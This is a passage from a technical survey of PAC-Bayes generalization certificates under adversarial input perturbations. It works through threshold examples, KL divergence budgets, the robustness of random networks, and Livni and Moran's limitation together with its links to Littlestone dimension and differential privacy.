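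This calculation assumes that training doesn't move the centre. Moving every weight by one prior standard deviation would add half a million nats.

A posterior with the same width in every direction would need a width of at least 0.0855, about 85% of the prior's, to stay within the budget of 22,100 nats at 60,000 examples. Alternatively, it could narrow about 12,200 weights to 0.01 and leave the others distributed as in the prior, where they add nothing to the divergence. Weights that barely affect the predictions can therefore stay noisy, so a large number of parameters doesn't by itself make a bound vacuous. For Gaussians with a different width in each direction, the second term becomes a sum over weights. *De-randomized PAC-Bayes Margin Bounds* (2020) uses this form and then extends the guarantee from the noisy predictor to the deterministic one, with a margin loss and further terms.

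The formula gives the divergence for one posterior. The same prior may permit another posterior with a much smaller divergence, because the Gaussian around a trained network may cover only a tiny part of the set of good classifiers. The lower bound from P(G) applies to every posterior, but nobody knows how to compute P(G) for a large network.

### Why noise helps and what it does to the errors

As s approaches zero, the posterior approaches a single network and its divergence grows without limit. The growth is slow, about 2.3 nats per weight for each tenfold reduction in s once s is well below σ. Any positive s gives the posterior a density and makes the divergence finite, but the noisy networks usually make more errors than the original one.

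Alquier bounds this increase for a loss that is L-Lipschitz in the weights, meaning that it changes by at most L times the distance the weights move. Gaussian noise of width s in d directions has a typical length of s√d, so the empirical risk rises by at most

L · s · √d.

The same limit applies to the worst-case loss over perturbed inputs if the ordinary loss is L-Lipschitz at every input, because a maximum of L-Lipschitz functions is also L-Lipschitz.

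With a million weights and s = 0.01, the noise has a typical length of 10. If L = 0.01, the empirical risk may rise by as much as 0.10. Reducing s to 0.001 limits the increase to 0.01, but under the prior of width 0.1 it raises the noise's contribution to the divergence from 1.8 to 4.1 million nats. Alquier chooses s = σ/√m, which adds about 5 nats per weight to the divergence at 60,000 examples. The square-root bound then rises by about 0.2 for a model with a thousand weights and by more than 6 for one with a million, before counting the noise's effect on the errors.

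Like the norm-based bounds, the Lipschitz bound is pessimistic because it allows for the most damaging noise. It also doesn't apply to the zero-one loss, which jumps when a weight crosses a decision threshold. Mustafa and colleagues instead measure the errors of the noisy networks directly to get a certificate. They also train the network with the noise present, which tends to produce weights that tolerate more noise.

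### Certifying one draw

A disintegrated bound certifies not the Gibbs classifier but a single classifier that the user draws once from Q and then keeps. In a paper separate from the work on averaged perturbations, Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021) trace the idea to Catoni and to Blanchard and Fleuret, both in 2007. Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*, prove a general version. Applied to the robust loss, it gives, with probability at least 1 − δ over both the sample and the draw of h from Q,

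kl( R̂_r(h) ‖ R_r(h) ) ≤ ( ln( dQ/dP (h) ) + ln(2√m/δ) ) / m.

The log density ratio at the drawn classifier replaces the KL divergence. The proof is slightly shorter than the usual one. If one draws a sample and then a classifier from P, the mean of exp(m · kl) is at most 2√m. If one then divides exp(m · kl) by dQ/dP, the mean of the result is at most 2√m when the classifier comes from Q, and the bound follows from Markov's inequality.

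This makes robustness easier to certify because a verifier has to check only one network on the training examples, instead of the hundreds that Mustafa and colleagues draw. The bound for the resulting deterministic classifier also doesn't need the factor of two required for a majority vote. However, the user must fix in advance the procedure that turns a sample into Q, whereas the ordinary bound holds for all posteriors at once. Someone who draws k classifiers and keeps the one with the best certificate must also replace δ by δ/k, which adds ln k to the numerator.

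Disintegrated bounds still require Q to be absolutely continuous with respect to P, which Leroux and colleagues list as a condition of both forms. If Q is a point mass on a trained network and P is Gaussian, dQ/dP doesn't exist. A Gaussian Q centred on the network meets the condition, but the guarantee then covers the classifier drawn from Q rather than the trained network itself. With a million weights and a standard deviation of s = 0.01 per weight, the drawn classifier is typically at a distance of 10 from the centre.

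It also does not help when the divergence is high. In the example with a million weights and equal centres, the log ratio at a random draw averages 1.81 million with a standard deviation of only about 700, so it is almost always close to the KL divergence.

Viallard, Germain and colleagues found that the log ratio can vary a lot between draws and is hard to optimize. They replace it with a Rényi divergence, which depends only on the two distributions. For the version of order 2, they calculate that the additional term is only about 0.002 with 5,000 examples and δ = 0.05. But the order-2 divergence is larger than KL, at 1.96 instead of 1.81 nats per weight in the Gaussian example, and it can be infinite when KL is finite. For two Gaussians, this happens if the posterior is at least √2 times as wide as the prior in any direction.

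## How worst-case perturbations shrink the set a prior must reach

A posterior that concentrates on a set of good classifiers must diverge from the prior by at least about the logarithm of one over the set's prior probability. Requiring robustness shrinks that set, because a robust classifier must be correct throughout a ball around each input, not only at the input. For a threshold on a line, one can compute the size of the set, the divergence and the certificate exactly at every perturbation radius.

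### Two inputs and one threshold

Suppose every input with label −1 is at c − s, every input with label +1 is at c + s, and the two labels are equally likely. The classifier h_t predicts +1 for inputs above t and −1 for all others. The attacker may move an input by any distance less than r, where r ≤ s.

Without an attacker, h_t classifies both inputs correctly when c − s ≤ t < c + s. These thresholds form an interval of length 2s. Any other threshold misclassifies exactly one input, so its risk is one half.

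With the attacker, the negative input can reach any point below c − s + r and the positive input any point above c + s − r. So h_t has zero robust risk exactly when

c − (s − r) ≤ t ≤ c + (s − r),

which is an interval I_r of length 2(s − r). If t lies to the right of I_r, the attacker can push the positive input down to t, where the prediction is −1. The negative input is still safe, because it can't get past c. The robust risk is therefore exactly one half, and the same holds on the left. For any posterior Q,

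R_r(Q) = ½ · (1 − Q(I_r)).

If r < s, any prior whose density is positive near c gives I_r nonzero probability. Conditioning the prior on I_r then gives a posterior with zero robust risk and a KL divergence from the prior of ln(1/P(I_r)).

At r = s, the interval contains only t = c. If the prior has a density, any posterior that is absolutely continuous with respect to it gives t = c probability zero, so its robust risk is exactly one half. The point mass at c has robust risk zero but infinite divergence. Posteriors that put only part of their mass on c have robust risk between zero and one half, and their divergence is also infinite. A prior with a point mass at c would solve the problem only for data centred there.

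The example depends on the attacker's moves being strictly shorter than r. The general definition of robust risk also allows moves of exactly r. Under that definition, if r = s, the attacker could move the positive input to c, and no threshold would be robust.

### Certificates as the radius approaches the gap

Take a uniform prior on the interval from −1 to 1, with c = 0, s = 0.1, m = 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05. The prior probability of I_r is then s − r. A sample that contains both labels reveals both input positions, so the learner can compute I_r and choose a posterior that makes no errors. With zero empirical risk, the PAC-Bayes-kl bound has a closed form:

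certificate = 1 − exp( −(KL + ln(2√m/δ)) / m ).

Here ln(2√m/δ) is 7.14. The standard certificate is 0.94%, with a divergence of ln 10 ≈ 2.30. At s − r = 10⁻⁶ the divergence is 13.8 and the robust certificate is 2.1%, so an attacker who shrinks the good interval by a factor of 100,000 only about doubles the bound. If the posterior makes no errors, the certificate stays below one half until s − r falls to about 10⁻²⁹⁸.

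At r = s, no such posterior has a finite divergence. On a balanced sample, every posterior with a density has an empirical robust risk of one half, so the best choice is to leave the posterior equal to the prior, which gives a certificate of 56%. A million examples would lower it to 50.2%, but no amount of data can lower it below 50%.

The divergence between the posterior and the prior grows quickly when a classifier has many parameters that all need to be right. Suppose there are 100 lines, each with its own threshold, and each example tests one line chosen at random. The attacker can move the input along its line but can't switch lines. If the thresholds are independent under the prior, the total divergence is the sum of the divergences for the individual lines. The table gives the certificates for posteriors that are right on every line.

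| r | s − r | KL for one threshold | Certificate, one threshold | Certificate, 100 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.94% | 21% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.0 | 1.01% | 26% |
| 0.09 | 0.01 | 4.6 | 1.17% | 37% |
| 0.099 | 0.001 | 6.9 | 1.40% | 50% |
| 0.0999 | 10⁻⁴ | 9.2 | 1.62% | 60% |
| 0.099999 | 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 | 2.07% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 0 | infinite | 100% | 100% |

A robust certificate requires ln(s/(s − r)) more nats per threshold than the standard one. This is 0.69 nats if the attacker can cover half the distance to the centre and 6.9 nats if the attacker can cover 99.9% of it. With 100 thresholds and s − r = 10⁻⁴, the total is 921 nats, and the resulting 60% certificate is worse than the 56% obtained without learning.

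More data would help in this case, because the divergence is still finite. With 10,000 examples, the same posterior has a certificate of 8.9%.

### When the collapse happens

The collapse at r = s requires data piled up exactly at the edge of the gap. Suppose instead that each input lies at a random distance z ≥ s from c, on the side that matches its label. At r = s, a threshold that misses c by a distance a has robust risk

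½ · Pr( z < s + a ).

If z is uniform between 0.1 and 1, a threshold within 0.001 of the centre has a robust risk of at most 0.06%. The uniform posterior on these thresholds has a divergence of 6.9, and its certificate on a typical sample of 1,000 examples is about 1.5%. The radius is the same as in the two-point example, and still only one threshold is perfect, but the prior now gives plenty of probability to nearly perfect thresholds.

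If a fraction p of the inputs lie at distance exactly s, a posterior with a density can have robust risk arbitrarily close to p/2 but no lower. The two-point example is the extreme case, p = 1. In a collection of photographs, only the closest pairs of differently labelled images would be at this distance, so p would probably be very small. For realistic data, the shrinkage in many dimensions at once seems a bigger problem than the exact collapse.

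Even in the two-point example, the problem lies with the certificate and the Gibbs classifier. A learner who takes the midpoint between the two observed inputs finds c once both labels have appeared, which happens with probability 99.8% in ten examples. A majority vote can also succeed. If Q has a density and its median is c, the vote is a threshold at c and has zero robust risk. But the usual bound on the vote's risk, twice the Gibbs risk, equals 1 here. The sharper bound for an attacker who can't see the drawn threshold also equals 1, because nearly half of the thresholds misclassify an input pushed almost to c.

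*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to constant factors, even for the worst choice of allowed perturbations. This holds whether or not some classifier in the class is perfect. The result is about what the best learning algorithm can achieve, and it doesn't imply that a PAC-Bayes bound with a given prior can certify the outcome.

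*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) proves that if the balls around the data points overlap so much that they form one connected region, no classifier can have zero robust risk unless the correct label is the same everywhere. In the two-point example, this happens once r exceeds s. The paper also proves that no non-trivial class is robustly learnable for every distribution from a sample of polynomial size. This seems to contradict the 2026 theorem because the two papers define an error differently. For this result, the classifier has to match the correct function at the perturbed input, so it can err in places where the data never appear. The 2026 framework, like the definition of robust risk used for certificates, keeps the label of the original input.

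### The best certificate a prior allows

The threshold example reduces to one number, the prior probability of I_r. Picard-Weibel and colleagues prove a general version of this reduction for bounds that depend on the posterior only through its average empirical risk and a divergence from the prior, and that never decrease when either increases. Their theorem covers the PAC-Bayes-kl bound but not bounds that also use the variance of the losses, such as those based on Bernstein's inequality.

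The proof takes any posterior Q and, among classifiers with the same empirical risk, replaces the density ratio dQ/dP with its average under the prior P. This moves mass only between classifiers with equal risk, so the average empirical risk stays the same. The divergence can't increase, because it is the prior average of a convex function of the ratio. So the best posterior weights classifiers by their empirical risk alone, and the best bound depends only on the distribution of that risk under the prior.

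When labels are random, a valid certificate falls below one half with probability at most δ. So a prior can support a useful robust certificate only if its draws reach low robust risk more often on the real sample than on a copy of it with random labels.

The second theorem compares priors. If, for every level of risk, prior A gives at least as much probability as prior B to classifiers below that level, then the best bound under A is at least as good as the best bound under B. The proof pairs each draw from A with a draw from B whose risk is no lower, then uses this pairing to turn any posterior for B into one for A with no higher risk and no higher divergence. The two priors can be over different kinds of classifiers.

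This theorem extends to an attacker if we keep the prior and the sample fixed and replace the ordinary loss with the robust loss. Every classifier's empirical robust risk is at least its ordinary empirical risk, so the attack shifts the whole distribution of risk upwards. The best robust certificate can therefore never be lower than the best standard certificate, and it cannot improve as r grows. (This also follows directly, since an attack cannot lower any posterior's empirical term and leaves its divergence unchanged.) A robust certificate can still be lower than a standard one computed with a worse prior or a poorly chosen posterior.

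### How much prior mass a target requires

Picard-Weibel and colleagues turn the second theorem into a minimum prior mass for any target certificate G. They use Catoni's bound, which is the same bound that Xu and Zhang state for worst-case losses, with λ in place of 1/β:

true risk ≤ empirical risk + λ·KL + λ·ln(1/δ) + 1/(8mλ).

In the most favourable case, the prior gives probability q to classifiers with no errors, and the posterior is the prior restricted to them. The empirical risk is then zero and the divergence is ln(1/q). To bring the bound down to G, the prior needs

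q ≥ (1/δ) · exp( −G/λ + 1/(8mλ²) ).

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = 1/(4Gm), where it equals exp(−2G²m)/δ. Classifiers with a few errors also help, so the theorem requires slightly less prior mass on a slightly larger set. For any α between 0 and 1, the prior must give at least α·exp(−2G²m)/δ to classifiers with empirical risk at most G/(1 − α).

This formula requires a prior mass of 5.3 × 10⁻¹² for a 1.5% certificate on MNIST, with 60,000 examples, δ = 0.035 and α = 0.1. The matching limit on the empirical risk is 1.67%, slightly above the printed 1.65%. A numerical calculation by Picard-Weibel and colleagues gives a stricter condition, a mass of 5.3 × 10⁻¹¹ on classifiers with less than 1% error. For a robust certificate, the same numbers apply to the empirical robust risk, and fewer classifiers meet the limit.

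Conversely, Alquier's introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds shows that, under a technical assumption on the losses, the bound is small if the prior gives probability at least e^(−mε) to classifiers whose risk is within ε of the best. For one threshold with s − r = 10⁻⁶ and 1,000 examples, this condition holds with ε = 0.014, consistent with the 2.1% certificate. At r = s, it fails for every ε below one half. Alquier takes the condition from research on whether Bayesian posteriors concentrate around the true parameter as data accumulate.

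These requirements are much weaker for a modest target. For a certificate of 0.4 with 50,000 examples, 2G²m is 16,000, so the prior mass only has to be of order e^(−16,000), or about 10^(−6,949). The PAC-Bayes-kl bound allows an even smaller prior mass, since a posterior that makes no errors could have a divergence of about 25,500 and still get the same certificate. The 100 thresholds with s − r = 10⁻⁴ need only 921 nats, which would give a certificate of 1.8% with 50,000 examples.

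Meeting such a weak requirement doesn't imply that a good certificate exists. With two balanced labels, a prior that assigns every label by coin toss puts more than 10^(−160) of its mass on classifiers with an empirical risk below 0.44. That is far more than the formula requires for a certificate of 0.4, but this prior can't yield one because its posterior can only memorize the sample. With ten balanced classes, random guessing reaches an error of 0.44 with probability around e^(−32,000), so the condition does rule out a random-guessing prior.

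Nobody has computed how much prior mass falls on networks that are accurate under attack, for neural networks of practical size. The available evidence is about how close random networks come to changing their predictions and how much prior mass surrounds a single trained network.

### How robust random networks are

Consider a network with two labels and mean-zero Gaussian weights. Reversing the signs of the last layer's weights reverses every prediction and is equally likely under the prior, so the average standard risk is one half whatever the data. Let v be the probability that a random network changes its prediction somewhere within distance r of a random input. The attacker then always wins on a fraction v of inputs and wins half the time on the rest, so the prior's average robust risk is

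½ + v/2.

De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, bound v from above. In the limit of infinitely wide layers, a random network behaves like a Gaussian process, meaning its outputs at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. They prove that, with high probability, any perturbation that flips the prediction at a given input is at least about 1/√d times as long as the input, where d is the input dimension and logarithmic factors are ignored. The result covers fully connected and convolutional networks and doesn't depend on the variances of the weights.

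Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, proves a bound in the other direction, showing that with high probability some perturbation of about 1/√d times the input's length flips the prediction. When the activation functions are odd (negating the input negates the output), at least half of all inputs of a given length have an output of zero or more, and at least half zero or less. In high dimensions, almost every point on a sphere is close to any set that covers half of it. Since the random first layer has no preferred direction, a fixed input behaves like a random point on the sphere.

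For convolutional networks, d in Daniely's theorem is the number of channels at each position. If the first layer acts on a three-channel colour image, d is 3 and the theorem gives no useful distance. The theorem is more informative for fully connected networks, where d is the full input dimension and the result roughly matches earlier ones.

The two theorems give the same scaling but very different constants. For a 784-pixel input and a probability of 95%, De Palma and colleagues' formula guarantees a safe Euclidean distance of about 0.002% of the input's length for a network without pooling. Daniely's formula for odd activations guarantees an adversarial example within 39% of that length. A certificate's radius would usually lie somewhere between these distances, where the theorems barely constrain v. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that their constants are not sharp.

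Their experiments support the predicted scaling. They attacked 200 random residual networks at ten random inputs each, for a range of input dimensions. For random images, the fraction with an adversarial example within a given distance grew roughly in proportion to that distance. If the proportionality were exact, about 5% of the inputs would have an adversarial example within one tenth of the median distance.

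A prior needs draws that are both robust and accurate, so adversarial distance alone can be misleading. A network that outputs the same label for every input has no adversarial examples, but its robust risk is one half on balanced labels. Picard-Weibel and colleagues point out that very deep, wide networks with Gaussian weights approach this case because their outputs become insensitive to the input.

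De Palma and colleagues consider a target network drawn from the prior, which labels the training inputs, and a second network drawn from the prior conditioned on matching these labels. They argue that, averaged over targets, the second network has the same distribution as an unconditioned draw from the prior, so it is exactly as robust at any given input as a random network.

Suppose that on average 5% of the training inputs are vulnerable, both for random networks and for the networks that fit a particular target's labels. By Markov's inequality, at least half of the prior mass on the fitting networks is on those with at most 10% of the inputs vulnerable. Restricting the prior to these networks gives a posterior with an empirical robust risk of at most 0.10 and a divergence at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats higher than that of fitting the labels without an attacker. At small radii, robustness would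 then add almost nothing to the divergence. This guarantee does not follow if random networks are vulnerable at nearly every input.

The assumption that a random network produced the labels is strong, and nobody knows how well it describes photographs. De Palma and colleagues tested trained networks on two-label versions of MNIST (odd against even digits) and CIFAR-10. Training hardly changed the adversarial distances on MNIST, but reduced them by a factor of about three on CIFAR-10. They suggest overfitting may be part of the reason, since accuracy was 16 percentage points lower on test images than on training images. Gradient descent may also favour less robust networks than conditioning on the labels would.

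There is also some evidence against starting from a random network. *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (2022) studies lazy training, in which the weights barely move from their starting values. If the random starting weights are large, the trained network keeps the vulnerability it had before training. With a Gaussian prior centred on those weights, the divergence penalizes movement away from them, so a posterior that stays close might have a low divergence but remain vulnerable to attack.

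### Prior mass around a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate how much of the initialization distribution lies in the region around a trained network where predictions stay nearly the same. They move from the trained weights in random directions until the average KL divergence between the original and new predicted probabilities reaches 0.01 nats, then combine the distances into a volume weighted by the prior.

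For a ConvNeXt image classifier with 3.4 million weights trained on CIFAR-10, the base-ten logarithm of the neighbourhood's probability under the prior was of order −10⁶. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability was one in 10^360,000,000. A posterior equal to the prior restricted to the ConvNeXt neighbourhood would have a divergence of a few million nats, or tens of nats for each of the 50,000 training images, so its certificate would be vacuous even without an attacker. A target of 0.4 requires a probability of 10^(−6,949), which is roughly a million orders of magnitude larger than the ConvNeXt probability.

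That comparison probably exaggerates the difficulty. The volume estimates tend to be too low because a few rare directions contribute most of the volume, and random sampling usually misses them. The estimates also cover only one connected region around one network, while a posterior could spread over every good network. For example, reordering a layer's hidden units gives equivalent networks elsewhere in weight space, and a single layer with 512 units has more than 10^1,100 orderings.

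The cutoff matters even more. A certificate of 0.4 requires only mediocre networks, whereas a cutoff of 0.01 nats requires nearly identical predictions. Over the small cutoffs that Scherlis and Belrose tested, the volume grew roughly as the cutoff raised to the power of half the number of weights. For the ConvNeXt model, loosening the cutoff tenfold within that range would therefore multiply the estimated volume by about 10^1,700,000.

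They also trained ConvNeXt networks to do well on the training images and badly on a separate set, and found that these networks occupied smaller neighbourhoods than normally trained ones. They didn't measure any adversarially trained networks, so it is still unknown whether robust networks occupy more or less of the prior than ordinary ones with the same accuracy.

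## Why no single prior is informative for every data distribution

For any fixed prior over thresholds on a line, some data distribution makes the prior probability of the good thresholds arbitrarily small, even though one threshold classifies the data perfectly. The certificate remains valid on such data but is vacuous.

### A point that the prior misses

Let P be any prior over thresholds, with or without point masses. At most countably many points have positive probability under P, so some point c has probability zero. Put the negative inputs at c − s and the positive inputs at c + s, with the two labels equally likely. As in the earlier two-point example, a threshold between them has risk zero and any other has risk one half. A posterior Q with risk at most one quarter must therefore put at least half its probability in the interval I between the inputs. The lower bound on the divergence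 in terms of prior mass then gives

KL(Q‖P) ≥ ½ ln(1/P(I)) − ln 2.

As s goes to zero, the intervals shrink toward c and their prior probability falls to zero. The divergence therefore grows without limit for every posterior with risk at most one quarter, however the learner found it.

A point mass in the prior helps only when c is exactly at that point. Suppose the prior gives positive probability to every rational number. If c is rational, a posterior concentrated on c has the same finite divergence from the prior however small s is. If c is √2, the total probability of the rationals within s of c tends to zero as s does. The prior fails at every irrational c that has no point mass, and there are uncountably many of these.

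An attacker causes the same failure even when the classes stay a fixed distance 2s apart, because the interval of robust thresholds shrinks toward c as the perturbation radius r approaches s. If there were no attacker, the interval of good thresholds would always have length 2s, so a uniform prior on a bounded range would handle every c inside that range.

The argument also covers Gaussian priors over the weights of a ReLU network. Along any line through the input space, a network of fixed size changes its prediction at most a fixed number of times. The probabilities that a random network changes its prediction at particular points therefore add up to at most that number, so all but countably many points have probability zero. Placing the two inputs on either side of a zero-probability point makes the divergence grow as before.

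The two-point argument doesn't rule out every prior over classifiers that can change label any number of times. For example, on a finite grid, a prior that labels every point by coin toss gives probability ¼ to the classifiers that get any two given inputs right, though it does badly on data spread over many points. The argument also doesn't rule out a prior chosen with knowledge of the distribution, since a point mass at c would give a divergence of zero.

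### A limit on every learning algorithm

A stronger result covers both of these cases. Livni and Moran (2020), in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, consider thresholds on the natural numbers and prove the following for any sample size m:

- for every learning algorithm that turns a sample S of size m into a posterior Q_S, and for every number N,
- there is a distribution D that some threshold classifies perfectly, such that
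- for every prior P, with probability at least 1/16 over the sample,
- either KL(Q_S‖P) > N or the risk of Q_S exceeds ¼.

The prior comes after the distribution D in this list, so it may depend on D in any way. The algorithm comes first, so it can't be tailored to D, but it may output classifiers that aren't thresholds or add any kind of noise.

If an algorithm has risk above ¼ on at most 1% of samples, the theorem implies that its divergence exceeds N on at least 5.25% of samples. A user therefore can't get a useful certificate with 99% probability on such a distribution, although the theorem allows good bounds on some samples.

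Learning thresholds is otherwise easy. Any algorithm that outputs a threshold consistent with the sample needs fewer than 50 examples to reach a risk below ¼ with 99% probability, whatever the distribution. One such algorithm is the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new input the label of the closest training input. Livni and Moran conclude that no algorithm with a useful PAC-Bayes bound can match the nearest-neighbour rule on every such distribution.

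### Why the prior can't follow the posterior

Suppose an algorithm sets its threshold at the largest training input labeled negative. The inputs are uniform on a million ordered points, the labels switch from negative to positive at the middle, and the sample has 100 examples. The threshold typically lies about 10,000 points below the middle, and its exact position varies with the sample. For any prior that doesn't depend on the sample, the average divergence is at least the entropy of the threshold, which is about 10 nats here. With 10^100 points instead, the average is at least about 227 nats, and the certificate for a sample of 100 would bound the error at only about 90%.

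Rounding the threshold to a coarse grid could reduce the divergence, but a different distribution could then have all its inputs between two neighbouring grid points, where the rounded thresholds can't separate the classes. The proof has to show that such a distribution exists for every algorithm.

It does so through a property called homogeneity. Two samples are equivalent if their inputs come in the same order and carry the same labels, regardless of the distances between the inputs. An algorithm is homogeneous on a set of points if the probability that its posterior predicts +1 at a new point x depends only on the sample's equivalence class and the number of training inputs at or below x. The algorithm that outputs the largest negative input has this property everywhere, but a rounding algorithm doesn't, because its output also depends on where the inputs lie relative to the grid.

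Ramsey theory, a branch of combinatorics, shows that any algorithm is nearly homogeneous on some subset of a large enough domain, meaning that its predictions there depend almost entirely on the relative order of the points. Livni and Moran take every set of m + 1 points, leave out each point in turn and run the algorithm on the others, under all possible orders and labellings. They record the probability of a +1 at the omitted point, rounded to a multiple of γ/(10m), where γ is a small constant, and call the resulting list of numbers the set's "colour". There are finitely many colours, so Ramsey's theorem gives a large subset of the domain in which all sets of m + 1 points have the same colour, and the algorithm is nearly homogeneous on that subset.

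The hard distribution is uniform over this subset, with labels that switch at its middle. Let p_i be the probability that the posterior predicts +1 at a point with i training inputs at or below it. If all the p_i were nearly equal, the posterior would predict +1 with almost the same probability everywhere and have risk close to one half. For an algorithm that learns, some p_(i−1) and p_i must therefore differ by at least γ/(2m).

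That jump occurs at a training input. Now move this input anywhere between its two neighbours, without crossing the point where the labels switch. The order and labels stay the same, so homogeneity makes the jump move with the input. The posterior therefore carries information about the input's exact position, which a prior fixed before the sample can't contain. If there are K possible positions, then for any prior the divergence is at least of order

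(jump size)² · ln K / ln ln K

for at least a quarter of them. With probability at least 7/8, the training inputs are far enough apart that K is at least the size of the subset divided by 8(m + 1)². A larger domain contains a larger homogeneous subset, so the divergence can exceed any N.

### What knowing the inputs changes

No single distribution is hard for every algorithm. Livni and Moran point out that a user who knows the distribution of the inputs in advance can avoid the problem with a finite cover, which is a finite list of thresholds such that every possible threshold agrees with one on the list except on a small fraction ε/2 of inputs. About 1/ε thresholds are enough. The user takes a uniform prior over the list and restricts the algorithm to it, so the divergence is at most the logarithm of the list's length. The user needs to know only the distribution of the inputs, because the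 list contains a good threshold wherever the labels switch.

If 50 thresholds are placed at evenly spaced quantiles of a continuous input distribution, at least one is within 1% of the probability mass of any true threshold. Choosing one of them adds at most ln 50 ≈ 3.9 nats to the KL term. If the chosen threshold errs on 1% of 1,000 training examples, the PAC-Bayes-kl bound at δ = 0.05 is about 3.3%.

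On a finite domain of n ordered points, the number of examples needed for a useful bound therefore depends on what the user is allowed to adapt to the input distribution.

| Adapted to the input distribution | Examples needed for thresholds on n points |
|---|---|
| Neither the prior nor the algorithm | of order ln n |
| The prior only | at least of order log* n |
| Both | a number independent of n |

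The first row covers priors over thresholds. Any prior over n thresholds gives at least one of them probability 1/n or less. When the data lie on either side of that threshold, the posterior's divergence from the prior must be of order ln n. A uniform prior achieves this order for every threshold.

In the second row, log* n is the number of times one must take the logarithm, starting from n, to reach 1 or less. With base-two logarithms, it is 5 for n = 2^64 and only 6 for n = 2^(2^64). Livni and Moran call this slow growth perhaps the biggest caveat of their result. They leave open whether a sample size of order log* n would suffice, and suggest borrowing ideas from private learning, where an algorithm for thresholds needs roughly (log* n)² examples.

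Another way around the theorem is to let the prior depend on a pool of inputs, but not on which of them were used for training. Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou (2021), in *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information*, pair each training example with one from a hypothetical "ghost" sample and let the prior depend on the unordered pairs. For the algorithm that outputs the largest negative training input, the prior can be uniform over the 2m pooled inputs. The divergence is then ln(2m) for every distribution, or 7.6 nats for 1,000 training examples.

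This requires a different bound with much larger constants. In Grünwald and colleagues' high-probability version, the confidence term alone exceeds 1 at δ = 0.05 until the sample has about 270,000 examples. Their result shows that the impossibility comes from requiring the prior to be independent of the sample, but it doesn't provide a practical certificate for small samples.

### Which classes escape the limitation

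Whether a class has a single prior that is informative for every data distribution depends on its Littlestone dimension. This is defined in online learning, where a learner sees inputs one at a time, predicts each label and is then told the right one. Some classifier in the class must be consistent with all the labels. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes the best learner makes on the worst sequence. It is infinite for thresholds on the whole line and about log₂ n for thresholds on n points, because an opponent can keep presenting the middle of the remaining range and contradicting the learner's guess.

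If the prior may depend on the data distribution, a finite Littlestone dimension d is enough to guarantee an informative one. Pradeep, Nachum and Gastpar (2022), in *Finite Littlestone Dimension Implies Finite Information Complexity*, construct a learner whose output shares at most about 2^d bits of information with the sample. This mutual information equals the average KL divergence of the learner's posterior from the best prior for that distribution. Their algorithm runs a more basic learner on many separate samples and outputs the classifier that appears most often. For d = 2, a 10% error rate and 95% confidence, it uses about three trillion examples, which is too many for practical use.

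The condition is stricter when a single prior must work for all distributions, and it involves differential privacy. A learning algorithm is differentially private if replacing one training example barely changes the distribution of its output. Under *pure* privacy, the probability of any set of outputs changes by at most a fixed factor. *Approximate* privacy also allows a tiny additive change.

If an algorithm is purely differentially private, its output distribution on a made-up sample can serve as a fixed prior. Replacing one example at a time turns the made-up sample into the real one. If each replacement changes probabilities by a factor of at most e^0.01, then 1,000 replacements change them by a factor of at most e^10, so the divergence from the prior is at most 10 nats whatever the data.

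Moran, Schefler and Shafer (2023), in *The Bayesian Stability Zoo*, prove which classes have a learner whose error tends to zero and whose divergence from the prior grows more slowly than the sample size. If the same prior must be used for all distributions, such a learner exists exactly when the class is learnable under pure differential privacy. If the prior may depend on the distribution, it exists exactly when the class is learnable under approximate differential privacy, which is equivalent to the class having finite Littlestone dimension.

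Some classes have a suitable prior for each distribution but no single prior that works for all distributions. *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension* (2018) cites work by Feldman and Xiao on such classes, which have Littlestone dimension 2 and are learnable under approximate but not pure privacy.

When a single prior works for a class, a random draw from it fits any sample of size m that some classifier in the class fits, with probability at least one over a polynomial in m. A learner can then draw from the prior until it finds a classifier with no training errors, and its divergence from the prior grows only like ln m. Moran and colleagues also show that a learner that is only slightly better than guessing, with bounded average divergence from a fixed prior, can be turned into an accurate one. Thresholds on the line have no accurate learner of this kind, so they have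 none that is even slightly better than guessing.

Half-spaces with a margin, meaning linear classifiers on data that keep a minimum distance from the boundary, are an exception. The margin assumption leaves labels near the boundary undefined, so the usual theory of classifiers defined on every input does not cover them. *Ramsey Theorems for Trees and a General 'Private Learning Implies Online Learning' Theorem* (2024) proves that private learnability still implies a finite Littlestone dimension for such partially defined classes, and lists the converse as open.

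### From standard risk to robust risk

The theorems of Livni and Moran, Pradeep and colleagues, and Moran and colleagues are about standard risk. Robust risk is never smaller than standard risk, so Livni and Moran's statement also holds for robust risk. This alone isn't very informative, since the attacker might be strong enough that no classifier has small robust risk on Livni and Moran's distribution.

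Fix a radius r and a robust learning algorithm, and let D′ be a distribution on ordered points in an interval of length 1 that some threshold classifies perfectly. Shifting every negative input down by r and every positive input up by r gives a new distribution D. Its classes are more than 2r apart, so the threshold halfway between them has zero robust risk. An attacker who can move inputs by up to r can undo the shift, so every classifier's robust risk on D is at least its standard risk on D′.

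One can therefore use the robust algorithm as an ordinary one by first shifting the sample from D′ in the same way. Livni and Moran's theorem applies to this combined procedure and provides a hard D′. On the corresponding D, for every prior, there is a probability of at least 1/16 that either the divergence exceeds N or the robust risk exceeds ¼.

Without an attacker, a single prior would be sufficient for these distributions. For r = 0.1, all the inputs lie in an interval of length 1.2 and the classes are more than 0.2 apart. A uniform prior on that interval gives the perfect thresholds a probability of at least 1/6, so the divergence need not exceed 1.8 nats. The attacker uses up the margin that makes this possible. If the classes were always at least 2r + g apart for some fixed g > 0, a uniform prior on an interval of length L would give the robust thresholds a probability of at least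 about g/L, and the limitation would disappear.

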